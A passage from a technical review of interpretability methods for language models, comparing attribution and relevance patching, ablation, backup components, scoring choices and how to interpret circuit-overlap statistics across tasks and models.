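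The gap was large on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits preserved none of the performance until they contained 1,000 edges. On IOI, circuits built from real patching scores preserved over 80% of the performance, while circuits built from either estimate levelled off at about 60%.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the difference between the two activations but replaced the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

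relevance-patching score = (a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the components that produced it. Each type of layer has its own rule. For layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, the rule treats the scaling factor as fixed. For a smooth activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

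The capped unit shows why this can help. Its output is 1 and its input is 3, so the ratio is 1/3 and the score is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which equals the true effect. They match only because the corrupted activation is zero. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be −0.5, but the score would be −0.83.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 IOI prompts. Each cell below lists the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

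| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching helped most with MLP outputs and the residual stream. Neither estimate was close to real patching in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. In the smaller Qwen2-0.5B, relevance patching had correlations of at least 0.92 with real patching, so the model family alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. These results all come from one task, and a study of larger models would need to check the estimates again.

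Li and Subramani later applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to the same six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' lists for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's lists for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the list more than changing the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG selected many more MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of its lists in the two Gemma models. An overlap between lists made with different methods is close to meaningless, and a finding that holds under only one method may be a product of that method.

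### Rankings on a common benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on several models and tasks. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes and measured how much of the model's task performance each circuit preserved. The score is the average distance from full preservation, so lower is better. They also trained one model to contain a known IOI circuit. For that model, the score is instead the chance that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

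| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
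| Component attribution | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Component attribution with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, though not in every column. Real patching was the best method for GPT-2 small and among the worst for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran real patching on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. Real patching also tests each edge alone, and the separate effects may not predict what happens when hundreds of edges are corrupted together. It is therefore the right standard for judging an estimate of a single edge's effect, but not necessarily for judging a whole circuit.

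Methods that score whole components look poor here partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes their circuits large by definition. The table is therefore weak evidence against comparing tasks by their heads and MLP blocks. It supports using integrated gradients to identify those components, since integrated gradients improved the component scores in every setting.

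The 2025 comparison did not include relevance patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested that method against integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using sparse-autoencoder features as components. The circuits found by relevance patching preserved about as much performance as those from ten steps of integrated gradients, and more in some conditions. Li and Subramani later found that the two methods choose different components. Together, these results suggest that quite different lists of components may each preserve the behaviour.

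### When two components hide each other

Redundancy remains a problem even with better gradients, because the true effect of removing one component may be zero. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and together they add 2 × min(A + B, 1) to the score. Either unit alone supplies the full 2 points, so removing only one leaves the score unchanged.

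| Test | Effect credited to A | Effect credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one unit | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching on the clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one unit in the corrupted run | 2 | 2 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ablate both units | 2 between them | 2 between them |

Suppose a task uses units A and B, and removing both lowers the score by 2 points, but removing either one alone has little effect. Single ablation would leave both units off the list of components that task needs. If another task activates only A, then A is needed there and goes on that task's list. The causal-importance overlap would include no shared unit, even though both tasks use A.

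EAP-IG finds both units here because blending the prompts weakens them together. With many steps, it would assign each unit 1 point. It can't find a backup that stays inactive throughout the blend and becomes active only when the main component is missing.

Ablating the main heads that move the name in IOI does little damage because other heads compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main heads and eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

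To find such backups, they measure every other component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set S:

backup score of u = (effect of ablating u with S removed) − (effect of ablating u with S present)

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores above zero. The score ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time. Scores measured only in the intact model did so 60% of the time for single ablation, 58% for EAP-IG and 67% for the improved attribution patching of Kramár and colleagues. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the rate to 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads rather than on disrupting the model in general. Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on one component's behaviour in the intact model can tell a fully silent backup from an irrelevant component.

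*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in IOI to two heads that are already active before the main heads are removed. These two heads normally lower the correct name's logit, and they lower it less after the removal. The remaining backup heads work differently. This is consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' view that many apparent backups are already counteracting the main heads, with effects that a signed measurement could detect before anything is removed.

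How often tasks have backups is also uncertain. Rushing and Nanda found repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, so ablating one head at a time may underestimate late heads in particular. But *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search that removed the circuit for recognising living things, reran EAP-IG on what was left, and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

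A sensible way to compare two tasks is to find each task's main set of components, remove it, and score the remaining components again on the same task. The analyst can then report the overlap with and without the backups. A large difference would mean that single ablation had hidden much of what the tasks share.

### Choosing the score

The lists also depend on how the analyst measures the output. The most common measure is the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. It cancels any effect that raises both logits equally, such as that of a component that signals only that a name should come next. The logit difference therefore works well for studying how the model chooses between two names, but poorly for studying how it comes to predict a name.

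Probability is easier to interpret but can hide harmful components. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a corrupted run gives the right one a logit 3 below the wrong one's. The right answer then has a probability of 4.7%. Restoring a helpful head that adds 1 to the logit difference (right minus wrong) raises this probability by 7.2 percentage points, but restoring a harmful head that subtracts 1 lowers it by only 2.9 points. Measured by logit difference, the two effects are the same size. With matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected both of IOI's known harmful heads using the logit difference but only one using probability, and they recommend the logit difference for this reason.

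A third choice, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's whole distribution of next-token probabilities has moved from the original. It works on any task and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. However, it doesn't show whether a component helped or hurt. It also makes plain attribution patching useless, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unmodified clean run, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because most of its gradients come from blended prompts.

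Averaging a component's effects across prompts can hide its importance. If a component adds 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their attribution estimates, which keeps the component from being missed but discards the direction of its effect. An overlap study can record both the signed and absolute averages.

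### Choosing the corrupted prompts

Patching identifies the components that matter to the difference between two prompts, so a different corrupted prompt can produce a different list of components for the same task. Heimersheim and Nanda give several corruptions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should be completed with "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
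|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, then Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary, then Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John, then Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary, then Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring and broader ones when testing whether a proposed circuit is complete.

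When two tasks are compared, their corrupted prompts should change the same kind of thing. If one set changes the facts in the question and the other changes the order of the answer options, the first task's list will include more components that retrieve facts, and the second task's list will include more that track options. The overlap could then be low even if the model handled both tasks in the same way. Matched prompts also need the same number of tokens, or at least a clear rule for which positions correspond.

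Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. This needs no second prompt, but it can push the model into states that no real text would cause. On a factual task in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the most important group of layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. On IOI, noise also made an attention head appear to hurt performance when it normally helps. They recommend replacing words instead.

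### Tasks without matched prompts

Many fine-tuning tasks, such as summarising a document or giving advice, have no single deciding detail to change in the prompt and no single token that counts as the answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form text and tasks without known corrupted prompts as open problems for their method. The available substitutes each measure something somewhat different.

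Zero- and mean-ablation need no matched prompt, but they again include the background components that patching was meant to exclude. An unrelated passage can also serve as the corrupted prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested this with two random pieces of text and found attribution patching only somewhat less accurate than on carefully matched prompts. The estimate still reflects every difference between the passages, including topic, grammar and style. Averaging over many unrelated passages keeps the result from depending on any one of them but doesn't isolate a particular difference.

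The score doesn't have to include a wrong answer. Kramár and colleagues used the log-probability of the clean text's next token, which an analyst can average over every token of a reference answer. Gong and colleagues instead measured the change in the model's whole output distribution, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability. Both scores mix the words that show the model did the task well with the many words that any fluent text would contain.

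A control task can remove some of this shared background. The analyst could ablate each component on the summarising task and on ordinary continuation of the same documents, then keep the components whose removal harms the summaries more. Like the contrasts used for activation lists, this causal contrast has the drawback that it drops components that both the task and the control need. If the content of the summary matters more than its wording, it may be better to turn part of the task into a question with a short answer, such as which of two people the document blames. Swapping the two names in the document then gives a matched pair, although the resulting list covers only that part of the task.

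## How far the active set and the needed set differ in real models

Experiments that measured both activity and causal effect in the same components have usually found that the two are only loosely related. The strength of the relationship depends partly on the experiment's design, especially on whether the experimenter measured damage on one task or on everything the network does. That choice explains an early dispute about image classifiers.

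### Selective units in vision networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

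Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a larger network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

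Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the damage to each class separately. One unit in their network, which recognises 365 kinds of place, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. A unit's selectivity again predicted overall damage poorly, but it did predict the damage to the worst-affected class.

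Both results can be right because overall damage is an average over classes. Suppose removing one unit lowers performance by 23 points on one class, 15 on another and none on the other 363. The average loss is 38/365, or about 0.1 points. If removing a different unit lowers performance by half a point on every class, the overall damage is about five times as large, although no class depends heavily on that unit. An analyst comparing two tasks should therefore measure damage on each task separately, because a general score, such as prediction error on ordinary text, can make a component look unnecessary even when one of the tasks depends on it.

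The largest of 365 noisy measurements tends to be high by chance, which could exaggerate the damage to the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random mixtures of units, which did less damage to any one class than removing real units. Activity was still an imperfect guide to need. A classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class correctly predicted the class most harmed by removing that unit only 38% of the time, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

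*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that the results may conflict because studies relied on ablating one unit at a time, which can miss redundant units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when researchers removed many units together.

### Features that respond to the input and features that change the output

Researchers often label a sparse-autoencoder feature in a language model by the text that activates it, then amplify the feature to steer what the model writes. Steering works only if the feature also influences the output in the expected way.

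In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features separate scores for these two roles. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature would promote most if it fed directly into the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

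Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. For example, a layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

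These scores probably overstate the difference between active and needed components. A feature with a low output score doesn't promote its listed tokens when amplified, but removing it could still do harm, because later layers may use its information. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model kept writing "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", so the feature affected the output without promoting its own token. Similarly, a feature with a low input score may still be active.

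The distinction still matters for steering. In Arad and colleagues' own runs on a standard benchmark, dropping features with low output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 (a factor of 1.9) in one layer of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 (a factor of 1.2) in another. The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their filtered features with lower scores from an earlier study.

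Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared what activates a feature with what it promotes in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They had a language model write one description of each feature from the text that activates it and another from the tokens it promotes. The same model then read a description and three sets of generated text, and had to pick the set produced by amplifying that feature. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2, it chose correctly 49% of the time from the activation-based descriptions and 57% from the output-based ones. Guessing would give 33%, so the activating text carries some information about a feature's effect.

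They also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the other 46, one description was broader than the other or the two covered different parts of the feature's role. One feature, for instance, fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, which makes sense in phrases such as "trade war". The comparison included only descriptions that had passed tests of both input and output, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

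### Tests with a known answer

Steering shows what happens when a component is amplified, but not whether a method has found every component that matters. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created a test with a known answer by storing new information in specific neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five methods could find those neurons.

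Ranking neurons by activation was far better than guessing at finding the neurons that held the information, but it came last overall among the methods. Integrated gradients and ablating neurons one at a time did somewhat better. The best method learned a mask that switches off many neurons together. When 0.1% of neurons held the information, this method found over 80% of them in three of the four models by selecting 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

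Randomly chosen neurons may not resemble those a model would use on its own, so Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had memorised during pretraining. They removed the 0.5% of neurons in each layer that each method ranked highest and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the passage:

| How the neurons were chosen | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
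|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned mask | 57.1 (second mask: 57.8) | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 46.1 | 25.9 | Not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 30.3 | 32.3 |
| Activation | 29.5 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Direct causal tests on single neurons are not always a much better guide than activation to what a group of neurons does. In Pythia 2.8B, activation did almost as well as ablating neurons one at a time.

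Removing the most active neurons also did more damage to other memorised passages than removing those chosen by integrated gradients. In Pythia 2.8B, it lowered accuracy on the other passages by 6.1 points, compared with 2.1 for integrated gradients, even though it damaged the target passage less. This suggests that the activation lists contained more neurons that serve many passages, which would raise the overlap between any two lists.

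In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference when they removed the weight rows that each method ranked as least important. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They zeroed the bottom 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 97.8 when they ranked rows by integrated gradients and 139,874 when they ranked them by average activation. Yet the activation ranking was more reproducible. Its rankings from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, against 0.965 for integrated gradients, so a ranking's reproducibility is not evidence that the model needs the rows it ranks highly.

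Much of this difference came from how many rows each method removed from each layer. When Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as integrated gradients had, but chose them at random, perplexity was 1,301. That was about a hundredth of the perplexity under the activation ranking, and using integrated gradients to choose the rows within each layer reduced it another thirteenfold. An overlap study can limit this problem by comparing the lists one layer at a time.

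### Where the gap is widest

Single MLP neurons seem to have the widest gap between activity and measured effect, though no experiment described here compares every kind of component on the same scale. The gap is partly due to the difficulty of measuring the effect of ablating one neuron. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. The summed effects of ablating the neurons individually were negative for every group, yet ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases. The paper concludes that single-neuron effects are too small to measure reliably at this scale, whereas those of whole attention heads are large enough.

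*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six changes the prediction greatly (median KL divergence 4.99). When those six are kept, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, removing the other MLP neurons in the same six layers produces a KL divergence of only 0.053. A list based on single ablations could leave out all six vowel neurons. Neurons that seem active but not needed are therefore often just not needed on their own, so it is safer to ablate groups.

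Even a reliable causal test may not identify a unique set of rows. Eswar and colleagues used two attribution methods to choose rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests. The two sets had few rows in common, yet removing either one produced refusals, while removing random rows from the same layers did not. An activation list and a causal list may therefore differ partly because the causal method found only one of several sets that would have worked.

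### Whether a control condition narrows the gap

Contrasting a task with a control removes components that are equally active in both, but it keeps components that respond to the difference between them and have little influence on the answer. The contrast measures only the difference in activation, while the attribution score used by Han and colleagues multiplies that difference by a gradient. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 5 between conditions and its gradient is 0.01, while another's differs by 0.5 and its gradient is 2. The contrast ranks the first neuron higher, but its estimated effect is only 0.05, compared with 1 for the second.

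Contrasts can still find neurons that influence behaviour. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models on puzzles in which the context implied one answer and the training examples had taught another. Reordering a puzzle's statements sometimes switched the model between the two answers, so nearly identical prompts produced different behaviour. Shifting the neurons most associated with the switch moved GPT-2 from the memorised answer to the inferred one in 83.7% of cases, but from the inferred answer to the memorised one in only 35.8%. This shows that the neurons together can change the behaviour, but not that the model needs each of them.

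Other results suggest a weaker match between the two sets. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected the 300 sparse-autoencoder features that best separated safety-related prompts from neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the output when amplified. This left 75 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 113 in Qwen3-8B and all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not consistently the best for steering it. In the work by Jamaa and colleagues described earlier, units chosen by contrast mattered no more than the least active ones.

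Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found neurons whose activations differed between contrasting inputs in similar ways in base and instruction-tuned models. Intervening on these neurons changed the behaviour under study only in the tuned models.

A well-matched control should therefore narrow the gap, but we can't tell by how much from these experiments, because none of them compared raw and contrasted activation lists against the same causal list. An analyst can check this for a particular task by ablating equal-sized groups from the raw list, the contrasted list and a random selection from the same layers, then comparing how much performance on the task drops.

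## Turning two sets of components into a score that means something

A Jaccard index of 0.3 can mean strong overlap, weak overlap or nothing beyond chance. To interpret it, an analyst needs to know the chance level, which is the score two random lists of the same kind would get, and the ceiling, which is the score two lists for the same task would get.

### The chance level

Suppose each of two lists holds a random fraction p of a model's N components. A component is on both lists with probability p², so the lists share about p²N components. Their lengths add up to 2pN, but that sum counts the shared components twice, so about 2pN − p²N components are on at least one list. The expected index is then roughly:

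J ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of the model on each list | Chance level |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.67 |

For lists of different lengths, holding fractions p and q, the chance level is pq / (p + q − pq).

The formula helps interpret the 24 to 26% overlap that Kabakibo and colleagues reported between top-40% neuron lists. This figure fits their other result better as a share of the whole layer than as a Jaccard index, because lists that share 68 to 72% of their neurons would have 27 to 29% of the layer in common. If it is a share of the layer, the overlap expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the Jaccard index is 0.43 to 0.48, well above the 0.25 expected by chance.

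Hanna and colleagues also test whether an overlap is too large to be chance. If the lists hold n and K of the N components, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they share exactly k:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities for the observed k and every larger value. A small p-value doesn't mean the overlap is large. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani list 851 neurons for addition, and this list shares an average of 25 neurons with another task's list. Chance would give about nine, so the excess is real, but the Jaccard index is still below 0.01.

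### When some components are likelier to be listed

The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to appear on a list, which is rarely true. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG, the attribution method that averages gradients between corrupted and clean prompts, gives each task a list of about 23 components, so the formula predicts an index of 0.05. The lists for two tasks share about 20 components, and each has about three of its own, which gives an index of 0.77.

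Almost all of that overlap arises because the method listed most of the MLP blocks for every task. About 22 of the 23 components are MLP blocks, and two random sets of 22 blocks out of 26 would have an index of about 0.73.

The same calculation gives a different answer for Llama-3.2-3B, whose lists hold about 20 of its 28 MLP blocks and 38 of its 672 heads. The simple formula predicts an index of 0.04, and the calculation by component type predicts 0.16. The actual index is about 0.35, roughly twice what chance would produce given the number of MLP blocks and heads in the lists.

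The preference for MLP blocks may be a fact about the model, since both tasks may really need nearly all of them. The adjusted chance level doesn't rule this out. Comparing a score with it shows only whether two tasks have more in common than any two tasks with that preference would. To calculate the adjusted chance level for a particular study, an analyst can shuffle each list many times within each layer and component type and average the resulting indices.

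### Lists of very different lengths

The Jaccard index can't exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one. In Gemma-2-2B, the neuron list for ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, has 173 entries, while the list for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has 6,874. Even if the longer list contained every neuron in the shorter one, the index would be only 0.025. Low overlap between neuron lists can therefore be partly due to their difference in length.

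Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, report a second measure that avoids this limit, the intersection over the minimum:

IoM = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

IoM equals 1 whenever one list contains the other. Its chance level is the fraction of the model's components on the longer list, which can be high. For example, Mondorf and colleagues studied a small model trained to edit strings of symbols, and its circuit for swapping the order of two strings contained 39% of the neuron activations. A smaller circuit chosen at random would have an IoM of about 0.39 with that circuit.

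### The ceiling

Lists built from different samples of the same task's prompts rarely match. To measure the difference, an analyst can split the prompts into random halves, build a list from each half and compute the index between the two lists. Two different tasks will seldom overlap more than one task overlaps with itself, so this split-half index serves as the ceiling.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared cross-task overlap with a ceiling and a chance level. They traced the connections, or edges, that five models use to grade text on five tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the same data shared 22.4% of their edges for rating Yelp reviews and 25.6% for RewardBench, a test of judging chatbot responses. Random sets of edges overlapped by 0.5 to 6.8%. A 20% overlap between these two tasks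 would therefore be close to the maximum the method could detect, even though it looks small.

The ceiling can also fall as models grow. Two of the larger models in the study, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, used largely the same components on different tasks, but the edges overlapped less. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model has several equivalent routes and the one that ranks highest varies with the sample of prompts. A low edge overlap in such a model may reflect unstable rankings rather than different mechanisms.

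A repeatable list can still be a poor one. The Yelp and RewardBench circuits in Gemma-3-12B were far more repeatable than chance would predict, but restoring their top 200 edges in a corrupted run recovered almost none of the model's judgement.

The ceiling also depends on what the analyst varies. Mondorf and colleagues trained five circuits for the same string operation from different random seeds and got an index of 1.0. This shows that their search is stable, but not that new prompts would produce the same circuit. Feldhus and colleagues reworded their instructions and found that the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the data overlapped with each other. Renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably. If two tasks use different templates, the fairest ceiling is the overlap of one task with itself across two templates.

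Lists from half the prompts are noisier than lists from all of them, which makes the ceiling too low for a comparison of full lists. The simplest remedy is to use halves throughout, comparing half of task A's prompts with half of task B's. The analyst can then place the result between the two reference points:

adjusted overlap = (J − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

With a chance level of 0.16 and a ceiling of 0.80, an index of 0.35 becomes 0.30. If the ceiling were 0.45, the same index would become 0.66.

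### Overlap across six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani studied addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task (IOI), the multiple-choice colour task and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's list contained the components they had kept for at least half of its prompts.

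The lists of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts. Under EAP-IG, the task's list covered a median of 88.6% of the components chosen for a single prompt. For neurons the median was 3.9%, so the task's list leaves out most of the neurons that EAP-IG chooses for a typical prompt.

The component lists that EAP-IG produced for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between the lists that EAP-IG and relevance patching produced for the same task. Neuron overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks. The exception was ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, whose index ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 depending on the model.

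To test whether a list was specific to its task, Li and Subramani zeroed the whole list and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own list with the damage from the others:

gap for A = (accuracy lost on A without A's list) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's list)

They repeated the test with mean-ablation. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

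| Components | Method | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Removing another task's heads and blocks did about as much harm as removing the task's own, but removing another task's neurons did much less. Sparse-autoencoder features gave similar results to neurons in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them. The gap between removing the task's own components and removing another task's was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, although the feature lists were only about a tenth as long.

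The gap for heads and blocks may be small partly because zeroing each list removes so much of the model. If zeroing any task's list breaks the model completely, accuracy falls equally far each time and the gap is zero, whatever the lists contain. Li and Subramani's list sizes fit this explanation. Lists with a gap near zero held, on average, about two-thirds or more of the model's MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, relevance patching listed only about a third of the blocks, and the gap rose to 13 or 14 points. Addition also had a specific list in most models when they kept only the top 1% of components. A specificity test is therefore more informative on short lists, because the model still works well enough for differences to show.

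### The components that two tasks share

In another test, Li and Subramani used only components that appeared for every prompt. They divided each pair of lists into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, then zeroed each part separately.

Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to a task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself, so appearing on only one task's list did not make a component specific to that task. But removing the components exclusive to addition lowered accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

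In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were on all six lists: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the token that starts every text. Another attended to the tokens relevant to each task, putting 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI. So a component that is important for every task can still process different information in each one.

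How Li and Subramani corrupted the prompts also affects which tasks look alike. For the colour task and both sets of science questions, they changed only the order of the answer options, which favours components that track the options over those that retrieve facts. Under relevance patching, the colour task overlapped with the science questions by 0.46 to 0.86. Li and Subramani point to the shared multiple-choice format as an explanation.

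### Whether overlap means a shared algorithm

Merullo and colleagues took the 78% overlap between IOI and their colour task as evidence that GPT-2 Medium solves both in much the same way. The overlap is too large to be due to chance. The model has 384 attention heads, so random lists of 29 and 28 heads would share about two, an overlap of 4%, whereas the real lists shared 25. Li and Subramani object that the shared heads might be ones that every task needs.

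Merullo and colleagues examined two other tasks, predicting a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. Only 17% of the components in the end-year circuit were also in the IOI circuit, and 22% were in the colour circuit. For capitals, 25% were in both.

These figures exaggerate the contrast with 78%. They are shares of one circuit rather than Jaccard indices, and they count MLP blocks, which the circuits for IOI and the colour task leave out. If we count only attention heads, the IOI circuit shares three of the nine heads in the end-year circuit (33%), four of the seven in the capitals circuit (57%), and 25 of the 28 in the colour circuit (89%). The colour circuit still overlaps most with IOI's, but some heads seem to be used in several tasks.

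The better evidence for a shared algorithm comes from the intervention described earlier, in which Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours. Doing the same to a fourth head from the IOI circuit raised accuracy further, to 93.7%. The heads that copy the answer also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The overlap count alone could not have shown that the heads interact in the same way on both tasks.

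The 78% figure is also not typical for two tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task since the strategy it requires looked similar to IOI. The overlap fell in larger versions of GPT-2, where the ten most important heads for each task had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of work on both tasks, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a shared algorithm.

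### Running one task's circuit on another task

Hanna and colleagues tested more directly whether overlap reflects a shared mechanism. They took the circuit for one task, ran it on another and corrupted every connection outside it. If the two tasks use the same mechanism, the borrowed circuit should still work. They measured its faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

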